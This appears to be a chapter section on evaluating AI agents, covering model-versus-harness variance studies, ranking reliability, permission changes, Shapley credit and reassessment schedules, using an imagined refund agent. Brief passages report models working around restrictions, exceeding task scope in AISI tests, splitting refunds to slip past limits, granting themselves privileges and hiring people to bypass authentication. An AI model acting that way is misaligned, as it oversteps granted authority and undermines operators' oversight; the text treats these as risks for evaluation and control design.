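Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran such an experiment on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix real software bugs. They built three harnesses. The minimal harness gives the model its entire history at every step and never retries a failed tool call. The improved harness summarises old steps, retrieves the relevant ones, shortens the tool descriptions and retries failures. The full harness also checks the work after every step, looks for repeated actions and can return to an earlier state. Each model ran twice under each harness, and the table shows the average percentage of tasks solved.

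| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Harness average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

They report variances rather than shares, but these nine averages are enough to work out the shares:

1. The model averages differ from the overall average of 58.11 by +0.06, +0.89 and −0.94. The mean of their squares is 0.56.
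2. The harness averages differ from it by −4.94, −0.11 and +5.06. The mean of their squares is 16.67.
3. The interaction is what remains in each cell. For GLM-5.1 under the full harness, the separate effects predict 58.11 + 0.06 + 5.06, or about 63.2. The real score was 65.5, so the interaction is about +2.3. Over all nine cells, the mean square is 1.81.

The model accounts for about 3 percent of the total of 19.04, the harness for 88 percent and the interaction for 9 percent. Including the differences between the two runs changes these shares little, because no pair's score changed by more than one task in a hundred between them. Run-to-run variation then accounts for just under 1 percent, and the harness's share falls to 87 percent.

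The paper's headline figure is that harness variance was 7.8 times model variance. The researchers calculated the variance of each model's scores across harnesses, which averaged 18.48, and the variance of each harness's scores across models, which averaged 2.37. Wang and colleagues later proved that both averages include the interaction between model and harness. Subtracting the interaction, 1.81, leaves 16.67 for the harness and 0.56 for the model. That ratio is nearly 30 to 1, so the published figure understates how much more the harness mattered than the model in this grid.

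Changing the harness also changed which model scored higher. Three pairs of models and three pairs of harnesses give nine opportunities for a ranking to reverse, and six reversals occurred. For example, GPT-5.4 scored higher than GLM-5.1 under the minimal and improved harnesses but lower under the full one. Three of the six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one extra task in one of the two runs. The other three depend on leads of at least two points, though even these might not hold on a different hundred tasks.

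The logs help explain the gains. Under the minimal harness, the agent often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier evidence or broke something else. The full harness caught failed edits and incomplete fixes before the agent submitted them. It also restricted tools to an approved list, while the other two harnesses were permissive. The share of the gains credited to the harness therefore includes any effect of this difference in permissions.

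### Finished products on medical tasks

Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they compared medical agents. They ran each of five models under each of five released harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on 107 tasks three times, for a total of 8,025 attempts. The tasks cover clinical calculation, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data and using a web browser for hospital administration. Averaged over the four areas, the model accounted for 58 percent of the variation in scores, the harness for 12 percent, their interaction for 12 percent and run-to-run differences for 18 percent.

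The averages hide large differences. On the patient histories, the harness accounted for 25 percent and the interaction for another 14. On clinical data, where the agents rarely succeeded, run-to-run variation reached 40 percent and exceeded the model's share. No harness was best for every model. The researchers compared the best harness for each model in each area with the runner-up, which gave 20 comparisons. The lead was clearly above zero in only two of them once the researchers allowed for the choice of tasks.

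Much of the difference in scores between harnesses came from whether the agent finished. For the calculations and patient histories, the researchers compared each model's scores on only the questions it had answered under every harness. In eight of the ten combinations of model and area, these scores varied by 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of questions answered varied by as much as 0.54. The ZeroClaw harness hit the one-hour limit on 50 of 96 calculation attempts with the model Qwen3.6. A shop that saw the same pattern in its refund agent should check for abandoned tickets before trying to improve the agent's arithmetic.

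To isolate single causes, Wang and colleagues built a harness with parts they could switch off. Normally it listed every tool, and the model called a tool by name. In one test, the model instead had to search for a tool and run it through a general command, although the tools themselves worked as before. The models usually found the right tool but then called it by name, and the harness rejected the call. This happened in 95 of 96 calculation attempts with Qwen3.6, which used three times as much text to reach the same score. On the patient histories, its score fell by 0.14. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored lower in all four areas. Its biggest drop was 0.15 on the browser tasks, though its score there varied by almost that much between runs.

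Each model had the same tools and the same weights in both conditions. The extra step mattered because of how these models call tools, and it affected the two models differently. In the released harness Hermes, switching off a similar search feature raised Qwen3.6's score on 12 browser tasks from 0.17 to 0.50.

### Larger and more varied grids

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, compared eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they estimated a gap of 0.451 between the best and worst models and 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses, so the range for models was 5.2 times as large. This ratio isn't comparable with the figure of 7.8, which is a ratio of variances. A range depends only on the two extremes and tends to grow with the number of things compared, and there were eight models but only four harnesses.

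The grid was also incomplete. Each model ran only under a neutral harness, Terminus-2, and its own developer's harness, so no GPT model ran under Claude Code and no Claude model ran under Codex. If Claude models suit Claude Code especially well, this design can't fully separate that fit from the general quality of Claude Code.

Shi and colleagues then selected 82 difficult tasks, which they call Harbor-Index, and their results on these suggest that fit matters. GPT-5.5 solved 28.0 percent with Codex and 19.5 percent with Terminus-2, a gap of seven tasks. Kimi K2.6, whose developer made neither of the harnesses it used, solved 6.1 percent with Claude Code and 8.5 percent with Terminus-2. Kimi's gap is only two tasks, from a single attempt at each task, so it could easily be chance.

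*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete grid. It tested ten models under seven released harnesses on 274 workplace tasks, such as correcting records and preparing the matching report, and gave partial credit for finished parts. Applying the same calculation as before to its 70 averages gives 51 percent for the model, 11 percent for the harness and 38 percent for the interaction. It ran each combination once, so the interaction figure includes run-to-run variation.

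One model, Qwen3.8-27B, accounts for over half of that interaction. It scored 65.1 with the OpenCode harness but 25.9 with Goose. Without Qwen, the shares become 71, 11 and 17 percent. Yao and colleagues inspected 261 of its attempts with Goose and found 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, nearly all of them to "read" or "read_file". Goose lets models read text files through a command line instead, which the other models used. The missing tool explains only part of the gap, since on some tasks Qwen also worked out correct decisions but never wrote them to a file.

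The choice of score also mattered. GLM-5.3's average partial-credit score was 68.6 with Codex and 70.3 with OpenCode, but it completed every part of a task 22 percent of the time with Codex and 36 percent with OpenCode. A shop that has no use for a partly processed refund should divide the variation in completion rates between model, harness and fit, rather than the variation in partial credit.

The table compares the three sets of shares. The final column is empty in the last two rows because, with only one run per pair, run-to-run variation cannot be separated from the interaction.

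| Tasks | Models × harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 3 × 3 | 3% | 87% | 9% | 1% |
| Medical | 5 × 5 | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Workplace | 10 × 7 | 51% | 11% | 38% | – |
| Workplace, without Qwen | 9 × 7 | 71% | 11% | 17% | – |

### Why the shares disagree

The experiments disagree mostly because the researchers chose different things to compare. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models with almost equal scores on a coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), then built harnesses that differed on purpose. Models this similar can't produce much variation in the results, and a harness with no retries or checks is bound to do worse than one with both. The researchers limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar ability, and they don't present 7.8 as a universal figure. They also acknowledge that the leaderboard scores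 themselves depend on harnesses.

The medical experiment used models of quite different sizes and harnesses that companies had already released. Released harnesses have usually had their worst faults fixed, which left less room for them to differ. Shi and colleagues deliberately included models from several tiers of ability, from Claude Opus 4.6 down to GPT-5 nano.

Adding a single model can change whether the model or the harness has the larger share. Suppose the programming experiment had included a fourth, much weaker model that scored exactly 20 points below GPT-5.4 under every harness. The model's share would rise from 3 to 80 percent and the harness's would fall from 88 to 18, even though the harnesses would help the original three models just as much. The choice of models had a similar effect in the medical data. Harness variance on the patient histories was 0.64 times model variance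 with all five models, but 1.45 times with only the three models in the main results, although the harnesses and questions were the same.

The model's share of a result also depends on how much of the work the harness does. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran seven models under the original harness of the trade-records benchmark, all seven submitted identical data, so the model's share was zero. The same models differed widely once they made the decisions themselves.

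These shares therefore apply only to the models, harnesses and tasks tested, and can't establish that harnesses matter more than models for agents in general. A shop that wants to know where to invest should build its grid from models it could afford and harnesses it could install, and test them on its own tickets. If it only needs to pick a configuration, it can ignore the shares and choose the pair with the highest completion rate.

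### Ranking models and ranking systems

A good fit between model and harness helps a company that will deploy both, but it makes it harder to rank the models alone. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 30,000 attempts on nine benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 harnesses. They measured reliability, the share of the differences between scores that reflects what the evaluator wants to rank, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete systems, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking the underlying models. Both rankings use the same scores, but the effect of fit counts as measurement error when only the models are being ranked.

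For models on one benchmark, the formula is

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/T + V_MH/H + V_R/(T × H))

V_M is the variance from lasting differences between models. V_MT is the variance from particular models suiting particular tasks, V_MH is the variance from particular models suiting particular harnesses, and V_R is the remainder. T and H are the numbers of tasks and harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks the terms divided by T but leaves V_MH/H unchanged. If V_MH equals V_M, an evaluator who uses a single harness cannot get a reliability above 0.5, however many tasks they add. With four harnesses, the limit is 0.8.

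Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by no more than about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153. They also estimated how closely the model rankings from two randomly chosen harnesses would agree. Agreement was 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. These estimates are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses. For Online-Mind2Web, the plausible range runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

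Harnesses can also change which tasks an agent completes without changing how many it completes. From the pooled data, Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84 percent probability that success on particular tasks depends more on the harness than on the model. Two versions of the refund agent could therefore have the same overall score but different effective action spaces.

### Whether a large interaction makes affordances relational

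These grids do not settle the dispute between Turvey and his critics. A result that depends on the particular pair of model and harness does not prove that what the agent can do is a relation between the two, for three reasons. The easiest to overlook is that the size of an interaction depends on the scale of measurement.

Suppose the shop tries an old and a new model with an old and a new harness and gets these completion rates:

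| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| New model | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The new model adds 23 percentage points with the old harness but only 15 with the new one. If the two improvements added up, the new model with the new harness would reach 0.96. It reaches 0.88, so the interaction is −0.08.

The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are 1 for the old pair, about 2.7 after either improvement and about 7.3 after both. Each improvement multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whether or not the shop has made the other one. On the log-odds scale, where multiplying becomes adding, the four values are 0, 0.99, 0.99 and 1.99, so the interaction is practically zero. The agents are the same in both calculations, so it would be strange if their affordances were relational in the first and not in the second.

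A manager deciding whether to pay for the new model should use the gain of 15 points, because the shop's customers care about refunds. Log-odds are often better for predicting an untested pair, because adding percentage points can give a completion rate above 100 percent. Hardy and colleagues split their variation on the log-odds scale, whereas the shares in the table above come from ordinary scores, so the two are not directly comparable.

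Some interactions remain when the scale changes. If one model beats another under one harness but loses to it under a second, that reversal will appear on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. The programming experiment had such reversals, and converting its scores to log-odds leaves the interaction at about 10 percent. A reversal that holds up over repeated runs is therefore better evidence that fit matters than a large interaction share is.

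But even a perfect reversal is compatible with dispositions. Suppose one model always writes amounts with a decimal point and another always uses a comma, and one harness accepts only points and the other only commas. Matching pairs complete every refund and mismatched pairs complete none, so each model and each harness averages 50 percent, and the interaction accounts for all of the variation. Turvey's account still fits this case, because accepting commas is a property of one harness, writing commas is a property of one model, and a refund happens where the two complement each other. Someone could establish each property separately, by reading the harness's code and looking at the model's output. Qwen's trouble with Goose has the same form, since Qwen tends to call a tool named "read" and Goose offers a command line instead.

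A relation can also exist where effects merely add. Being taller than someone is a relation, but it depends only on the difference between two heights, with no interaction. The same is true of affordances in Warren's stairs example. The logarithm of his ratio of step height to leg length is the logarithm of step height minus the logarithm of leg length, so the step and the leg contribute separately on a logarithmic scale. Someone who accepts Stoffregen's view has no reason to give it up because of this.

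A large interaction gives an evaluator a reason to test model-harness pairs. In the workplace grid, the averages for Qwen3.8-27B and Goose together predict a score of about 50, but the pair scored 26. Where the interaction is small on a suitable scale, the evaluator can test a new model with one or two harnesses and estimate the rest. Followers of Turvey and followers of Stoffregen can make this decision about testing in the same way.

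### What to disclose

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks can be used to compare models only if the evaluator uses one specified harness for all of them or varies the harness and reports the effect. Either way, they want the evaluator to publish the harness card mentioned earlier. The table shows the card's seven parts, filled in for an imaginary version of the refund agent.

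| Part | What to disclose | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, its file and network access, and its limits on time and steps | Simulated payment service; no internet; ten minutes and 30 steps per ticket |
| Tools | The tools, their descriptions and the form of error messages | Five tools, all listed by name; amounts in dollars; decimal commas converted |
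| Context | How much text the model receives, and what the harness summarises, retrieves or remembers | Full ticket; summaries of older messages; notes from earlier tickets |
| Scheduling | Rules for retrying, handing over and stopping | Three tries for a lookup, one for a refund; stops when the model replies without a tool call |
| Observability | Which records the evaluator keeps | Every tool call and the final payment records |
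| Verification | Checks on the model's output | Order number must exist before a refund request goes out |
| Governance | Permissions, blocked actions and human approval | Payment service blocks more than 100 dollars per order without an employee's approval |

By itself, the card doesn't make two scores comparable, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not stop a developer from choosing whichever harness makes its model look best.

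A harness card also doesn't record whether the benchmark measures what it is meant to. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues propose a "validity card" for this, which records whether the model makes the decisions under test and whether the scoring can distinguish correct work from work that only looks correct. Each entry is a pass, a fail or "not probed", so that readers don't mistake a missing check for a successful one.

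An evaluator who has run a grid should label its statistics carefully, because two measures of the same interaction can differ widely. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the number of ranking reversals along with partial eta squared, which is SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_run). In their own experiment, partial eta squared is about 0.92 when calculated from the scores of the separate runs, but the interaction accounts for only 9 percent of the total variation. The figures differ because partial eta squared leaves out the model and harness effects and compares the interaction only with run-to-run noise. Zhang, Xu and colleagues warn that partial eta squared tends to be too high in small grids and that a large value doesn't guarantee any reversals.

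The most useful thing to publish is the full table of scores, with one entry for every run of every model-harness pair. Readers can then drop a model they would never use, switch to log-odds or count reversals. The 38 percent interaction in the workplace experiment would be hard to interpret on its own, but Yao and colleagues published all 70 averages, so readers can see that most of it comes from one model and two harnesses that suit it badly.

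## Reassessing when tools, permissions and skill change together

The experiments on models and harnesses varied only those two things. A company that runs an agent often changes three things together. It buys a better model, connects new tools to it and then gives the combined system more permissions. If the company tests each change separately, it can badly misjudge what the agent will do after all three.

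Suppose the shop collects 100 difficult returns that its employees have been handling. In half of them the correct refund is 100 dollars or less, and in the other half it is between 100 and 500 dollars. The shop is considering three changes:

- **Model:** a more skilful model would replace the present one.
- **Tools:** the present lookup tool shows only the first three items of an order. A new one would show the whole order, and a calculator would apply the discounts.
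- **Permissions:** the payment service would raise its limit from 100 to 500 dollars per order.

The shop runs all 100 tickets under every combination, using a simulated payment service. A ticket counts as complete if the correct refund goes out without an employee's help.

| What changes | Small returns completed (of 50) | Large returns completed (of 50) | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
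| Model | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Tools | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Permissions | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Model and tools | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Model and permissions | 20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Tools and permissions | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| All three | 50 | 40 | 0.90 |

The three changes raise the completion rate by 0.10, 0.10 and zero when made separately, a total of 0.20, but by 0.80 when made together. If the shop requires a completion rate of 0.8, these returns are within the agent's effective action space in only one of the eight configurations, the one with all three changes.

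The higher limit makes no difference until the agent can see the orders it applies to. Every large return, and 30 of the small ones, involves an item that the old lookup tool leaves out, so even a perfect model could complete only 20 tickets with that tool.

Testing pairs of changes improves the prediction, but it is still too low. Changing the model and tools together adds 0.20 more than the sum of their separate gains, as does changing tools and permissions together. Adding these extra gains to the single ones gives a prediction of 0.70, well below the actual 0.90. The shortfall remains on the log-odds scale, where the single changes predict a rate of 0.36, and the single changes and pairs together predict 0.73.

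When only the permissions change, the completion rate stays at 0.10, but each of the agent's mistakes can now cost the shop up to 500 dollars. This result is the easiest to misread because the completion rate doesn't measure those losses, so a tester might record the higher limit as harmless.

### Sharing the credit

A manager might still ask how much of the gain came from each change, perhaps to decide which team deserves a larger budget. The answer depends on the order in which we imagine the shop making the changes.

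| Order | Gain from model | Gain from tools | Gain from permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, tools, permissions | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Model, permissions, tools | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Tools, model, permissions | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Tools, permissions, model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Permissions, model, tools | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Permissions, tools, model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

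The averages in the last row are the Shapley values of the three changes. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed this method in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For n changes, the share of change i is

φ_i = (1/n!) Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders, B is the set of changes that come before i in a given order, and v is the completion rate with a given set of changes. Before rounding, the three shares add up to exactly 0.80.

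Shapley proved that this is the only method that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole gain, changes that contribute equally in every combination get equal shares, and a change that never contributes gets nothing. Finally, if someone adds two scores together, such as completed small returns and completed large returns, each change's share of the combined score is the sum of its shares of the two. These are sensible rules for sharing credit, but nothing about the agent requires them.

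The shares also depend on what counts as one change. If a vendor sold the model and tools as a single upgrade, there would be two changes to divide the gain between. The upgrade would get 0.60 and the permissions would get 0.20, up from 0.17, even though the agent did the same thing on every ticket.

For this reason, a Shapley value doesn't locate the affordance. A share of 0.37 for the tools doesn't mean that a corresponding part of the power to issue refunds is in the back office. A large return requires both the new tools and the new permissions, however the manager divides the credit. Like a large interaction, the shares are compatible with both Turvey's account and Stoffregen's.

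The shares are also a poor guide to how much the completion rate would fall if the shop reversed one change. Going back to the old tools would lower it by 0.70, because the other changes depend on the new tools. Going back to the old model would lower it by 0.50, and restoring the old limit would lower it by 0.40. These losses add up to 1.60, twice the gain from all three changes together.

### When one part catches up with another

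A better model can do more with the same permissions. With the new tools and permissions in place, replacing the model raises the completion rate from 0.40 to 0.90. Unwanted outcomes can also become more likely. If the payment service checks each request separately, the old model might give up after a large refund is rejected, while a new one might split it into smaller requests. The same permissions would then no longer prevent large refunds.

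Apollo Research expected something similar with scaffolding. In 2023, it judged that AI systems were too unreliable to use their scaffolding fully, and that slightly more capable systems might do far more with it. Zhu and Cai argue, contrary to most companies' habits, that a narrow agent with strong evidence behind it may warrant broad use within its scope, while a more capable agent may warrant less authority if its actions are hard for people to check.

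Tools can also hold a newer model back. The shop's developers might have limited the lookup tool to three items because an earlier model mixed up longer lists. The new model can read the whole order, but the old tool doesn't show it. The new model gains 30 percentage points with the new tools but only 10 with the old one, so a shop that tested it only with the old tool might decide that it isn't worth the price. When a model changes, the evaluator should list the parts of the harness that compensate for an older model's weaknesses, such as shortened lists or compulsory extra steps, and try the new model without them. Some of these parts may have had a second use, though, as the three-item limit also reveals less about each customer.

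Changes that the agent makes itself are the hardest to notice. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, and so could give itself more resources or higher privileges. An agent can also extend what it can do by hiring people. Zhu and Cai describe RentAHuman, a marketplace where an agent can search for people, advertise a task, check evidence that it was done and release the payment. They cite a study by Pulak Mehta of 303 tasks on the site, 99 of which came through channels meant for programs. Some of the tasks involved impersonating someone or getting around authentication. The study covers one site at one moment, so it doesn't show how common such tasks are elsewhere. But an agent with a spending allowance and access to a site like this could pay someone to make a phone call or pass an identity check, and neither ability would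 appear in an inventory of its tools.

Memory is a more ordinary case. Apollo notes that auditors can check a fixed document database once but must constantly audit one that grows while the system runs. The refund agent's notes on earlier tickets grow in this way. If it writes down a shortcut on Monday, it may handle Tuesday's tickets differently even though no employee has changed anything.

### Enforced permissions and stated rules

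How much of an assessment still holds after the model changes depends partly on whether software enforces the permissions or the model only reads them as rules. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models did things the company had not intended, including working around restrictions, although the company considers the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. A model without a connection can't reach a website, whether or not it follows instructions.

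Operators can also be wrong about what their software enforces. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, internet access was deliberate, and only the scope of the task was supposed to limit its use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond that scope in nine of 43 runs. An evaluator should therefore record separately what the operator means to allow, what the instructions tell the model, and what the software permits when tested.

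A limit in the code and a written rule also need different tests. The evaluator can check the shop's new limit by sending the payment service a request for 501 dollars, without running a model. A few such requests are enough, including a large refund split into smaller ones, because the code treats identical requests identically. The result holds until someone changes the code or the credentials. Checking a written rule against large refunds means running the agent and counting violations. As with exports of the customer table, showing that violations are rare takes hundreds of runs. Those runs are evidence about one model with one prompt, so the shop has to repeat them after changing either. A written rule takes a minute to add, but with retesting over several upgrades it can easily take more work than a limit in the code.

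How well an enforced limit prevents an outcome depends partly on the model. A more skilful model may find another route to the same outcome, for example when a filter only masks an affordance and leaves the credentials working. After a model change, the evaluator can keep the earlier result for the limit itself but should search again for other routes.

Zhu and Cai want authority to take a form that software can check, because ordinary instructions leave too much unspecified. "Handle my travel", for example, doesn't set a spending limit or say whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. They propose grants that name a resource, the permitted operations, a maximum value, an expiry date and the conditions for renewal. The refund agent's grant might cover refunds from one payment account, up to 500 dollars per order, until the end of March, and forbid the agent to pass the permission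 to another agent. If everyone forgot to review the grant, it would lapse instead of staying in force as an ordinary permission would, and someone at the shop would soon notice the unpaid refunds.

Human approval is an enforced permission that can weaken even when nobody changes the rule. Suppose the shop keeps the 100-dollar limit and has an employee approve larger refunds. The old agent sends the employee few usable requests, so the employee reads each one closely. With the new model and tools, the agent sends many more requests, and four-fifths of them are correct. Zhu and Cai warn that people grow used to approval prompts and may confirm whatever an agent presents with confidence. They recommend measuring whether reviewers detect a planted error. The shop should repeat that test when the volume of requests rises.

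### What should trigger a reassessment

Apollo proposes auditing every expansion of a system's affordances, which includes giving it new tools, releasing it to more people, letting it learn from live interactions, adding scaffolding and changing guardrails. These audits can include risk assessments and scenario planning as well as tests. Apollo also calls for new audits when developers change a system's prompts or retrieval database, and for audits of further training in proportion to the capability it adds. It notes that a small amount of training can have a large effect, citing a method that greatly improved a model's performance using between 0.1 and 1 percent of the original computation.

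Apollo thinks more auditing is necessary as either capabilities or affordances increase. That is a sensible starting point, but the shop example suggests assessing the two together, because the same rise in the refund limit adds nothing with the old model and tools and 0.40 with the new ones. Apollo's rule also applies only when somebody proposes a change, so it would miss credentials that an agent obtained without asking.

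Stix and colleagues cover that gap by recommending reassessment at specified intervals as well as whenever the risk profile changes. They don't set the intervals. The other half of the rule is hard to apply by itself, since an operator may need an assessment to discover that the risk profile has changed. It becomes practical if the operator translates it into events that someone can observe, as in this list for the shop:

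| Event | Earlier results that lapse | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Completion rates and compliance with written rules | The full configuration, and other routes around enforced limits |
| New tool or tool description | Rates for every outcome the tool could help to produce | Those outcomes, including sequences that combine old and new tools |
| Wider permission | Rates for outcomes that the old limit blocked, and estimates of what mistakes cost | Requests just above and below the new limit, then the full configuration |
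| Removed tool or narrower permission | Rates for outcomes that relied on it | A direct request to confirm the block, then a search for other routes |
| Edited prompt, memory or documents | Completion rates and compliance with written rules | A sample of ordinary tickets and forbidden requests |
| Signs that the agent has gained new means | All results for outcomes those means allow | The same outcomes, after withdrawing the new means |
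| Three months without a known change | None automatically | A fresh sample of recent tickets |

The shop should decide in advance what it will do if a test goes badly. Apollo argues that evaluations serve little purpose without enforceable plans for acting on them, such as stopping a deployment.

The developers of the most advanced models have their own rules, which focus on severe risks and in 2025 were based mainly on what a model could do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) tracked capabilities in particular areas, including biology and chemistry. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, systems that reach a "High" level need sufficient safeguards before deployment,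 and those at a "Critical" level also need them during development. OpenAI also committed to reassessing those safeguards.

The 2026 documents focus more on how companies use their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that are moderately capable of acting on their own and of subterfuge. A system could therefore cross this threshold by gaining wider access, with no change to its weights. The policy also requires Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These describe the safety of its models at the time of publication and weigh capabilities, threats and safeguards together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally, and in some cases to internal use where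 a model might circumvent oversight.

When the shop changes its tools or harness, these rules can only partly replace its own tests. A Risk Report can be several months old when the shop connects a tool, and it covers catastrophic risk rather than mistaken refunds. The European Commission's code is closer to Apollo's proposal because it lets developers tie extra evaluations to affordances. But a developer can't test a private tool that a customer builds after the model's release.

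Outside readers also have limited means of checking the reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency of Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting, although Anthropic's policy provides for external review. The frameworks themselves can go out of date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI now considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. A periodic review should therefore cover the triggers and thresholds as well as the agent.

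### Which combinations to test first

If the shop can make or skip each of three changes, there are eight combinations, and with ten changes there are 1,024. Testing each combination on 100 tickets would take 800 runs for three changes and 102,400 for ten.

The shop should first test the configuration it intends to deploy and the present one on the same tickets. These two tests alone would have revealed the jump from 0.10 to 0.90. It should then test the intended configuration with each change left out in turn. These tests show which changes the result depends on, and they cover the configurations the shop is likely to end up with when something goes wrong, for example if it has to bring back the old model for a day. This plan needs five combinations instead of eight for three changes, and 12 instead of 1,024 for ten. The shop couldn't calculate Shapley values from so few, but it doesn't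 need them to decide whether to deploy.

Software testers often use pairwise testing, which reduces the number of tests by picking a small set of configurations in which every pair of settings occurs. With three changes, four configurations are enough: one with no changes and three with exactly two changes each. For the shop, these give rates of 0.10, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40. None of them includes all three changes, so the plan misses the only configuration that passes the threshold. Pairwise testing is good at finding faults that two settings cause together, but the shop should also test the configuration it intends to use.

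If the shop makes the changes in stages, it also has to test each stage that real customers will encounter. It would be better to widen the permissions last, because introducing the new tools and permissions before the new model would give the shop an agent that completed 40 percent of these tickets and could make mistakes of up to 500 dollars on the rest. Apollo similarly recommends releasing systems in stages, so that evaluators can estimate the systems' capabilities before the systems gain large affordances. The evaluator can still test the wider permissions early by raising the limit in the simulated payment service.

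Testing for harmful outcomes can reasonably begin with the most permissive combination the shop might use, which is the strongest model with every tool and the highest limit. If hundreds of determined attempts produce no harm, the narrower combinations are probably safer still, and a few spot checks may be enough. Apollo suggests adding a margin by fine-tuning the model to produce the behaviour. This can give an approximate upper limit on what prompting alone could achieve, so the result is more likely to hold when someone invents a better prompt.

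Less access is not always safer, however. An agent with the higher limit and the old lookup tool might refund a whole order after seeing only three of its items, a mistake the new tool would prevent. The evaluator should add combinations like this one, in which the agent keeps a powerful permission but loses the information or check that made it safe.

### How long a result stays valid

A result is valid for the configuration that produced it, and an expiry date only guards against unnoticed changes. Zhu and Cai recommend linking every result to the versions of the model and harness behind it. The shop should also record the tools, the prompt, the enforced limits and the date it copied the memory. When a customer complains in June, an employee can then check whether the March test covered the agent that handled the ticket. A model that runs on a developer's servers could change between tests,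 so the shop should request a fixed version if the developer offers one.

A small regular test can detect many unannounced changes. Suppose the full agent completes 90 percent of tickets, and every week the shop runs 50 new ones and raises an alarm if fewer than 40 succeed. If nothing has changed, a false alarm will occur in about 1 percent of weeks, or roughly once every two years. If the true rate has fallen to 70 percent, the test has about a 92 percent chance of raising the alarm that same week. But if the rate has fallen only to 85 percent, the chance is about 12 percent. To detect a five-point drop reliably, the shop would need to run more tickets or combine several weeks of results.

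This test takes 2,600 runs a year, compared with 500 for the five-combination plan after a major change. A small shop may not have the resources to run both after every edit to its prompt. It could run the weekly test after minor edits and keep the larger plan for new models, tools and permissions. Anthropic acknowledges the same pressure on developers in its policy, noting that a developer might provide one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. That saves a great deal of work and is reasonable as long as the models in the category have similar skill and access. For the refund agent, a category that included both the 100-dollar and the 500-dollar limit would be too broad.

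Adding more test tickets is an inefficient way to look for rare mistakes. If the agent pays the wrong person once in 1,000 tickets, a weekly sample of 50 will include such a payment in only about 5 percent of weeks. The shop can instead have a program compare every real refund with the order and the customer's account, which takes very little work per ticket. Zhu and Cai also recommend counting how many real tasks an agent attempts, declines, hands to a person, or has to reverse, since changes in those numbers can reveal problems that don't show up in the completion rate. These checks find mistakes only after the agent has made them, so the shop needs an enforced limit to prevent any outcome that would be unacceptable even once.
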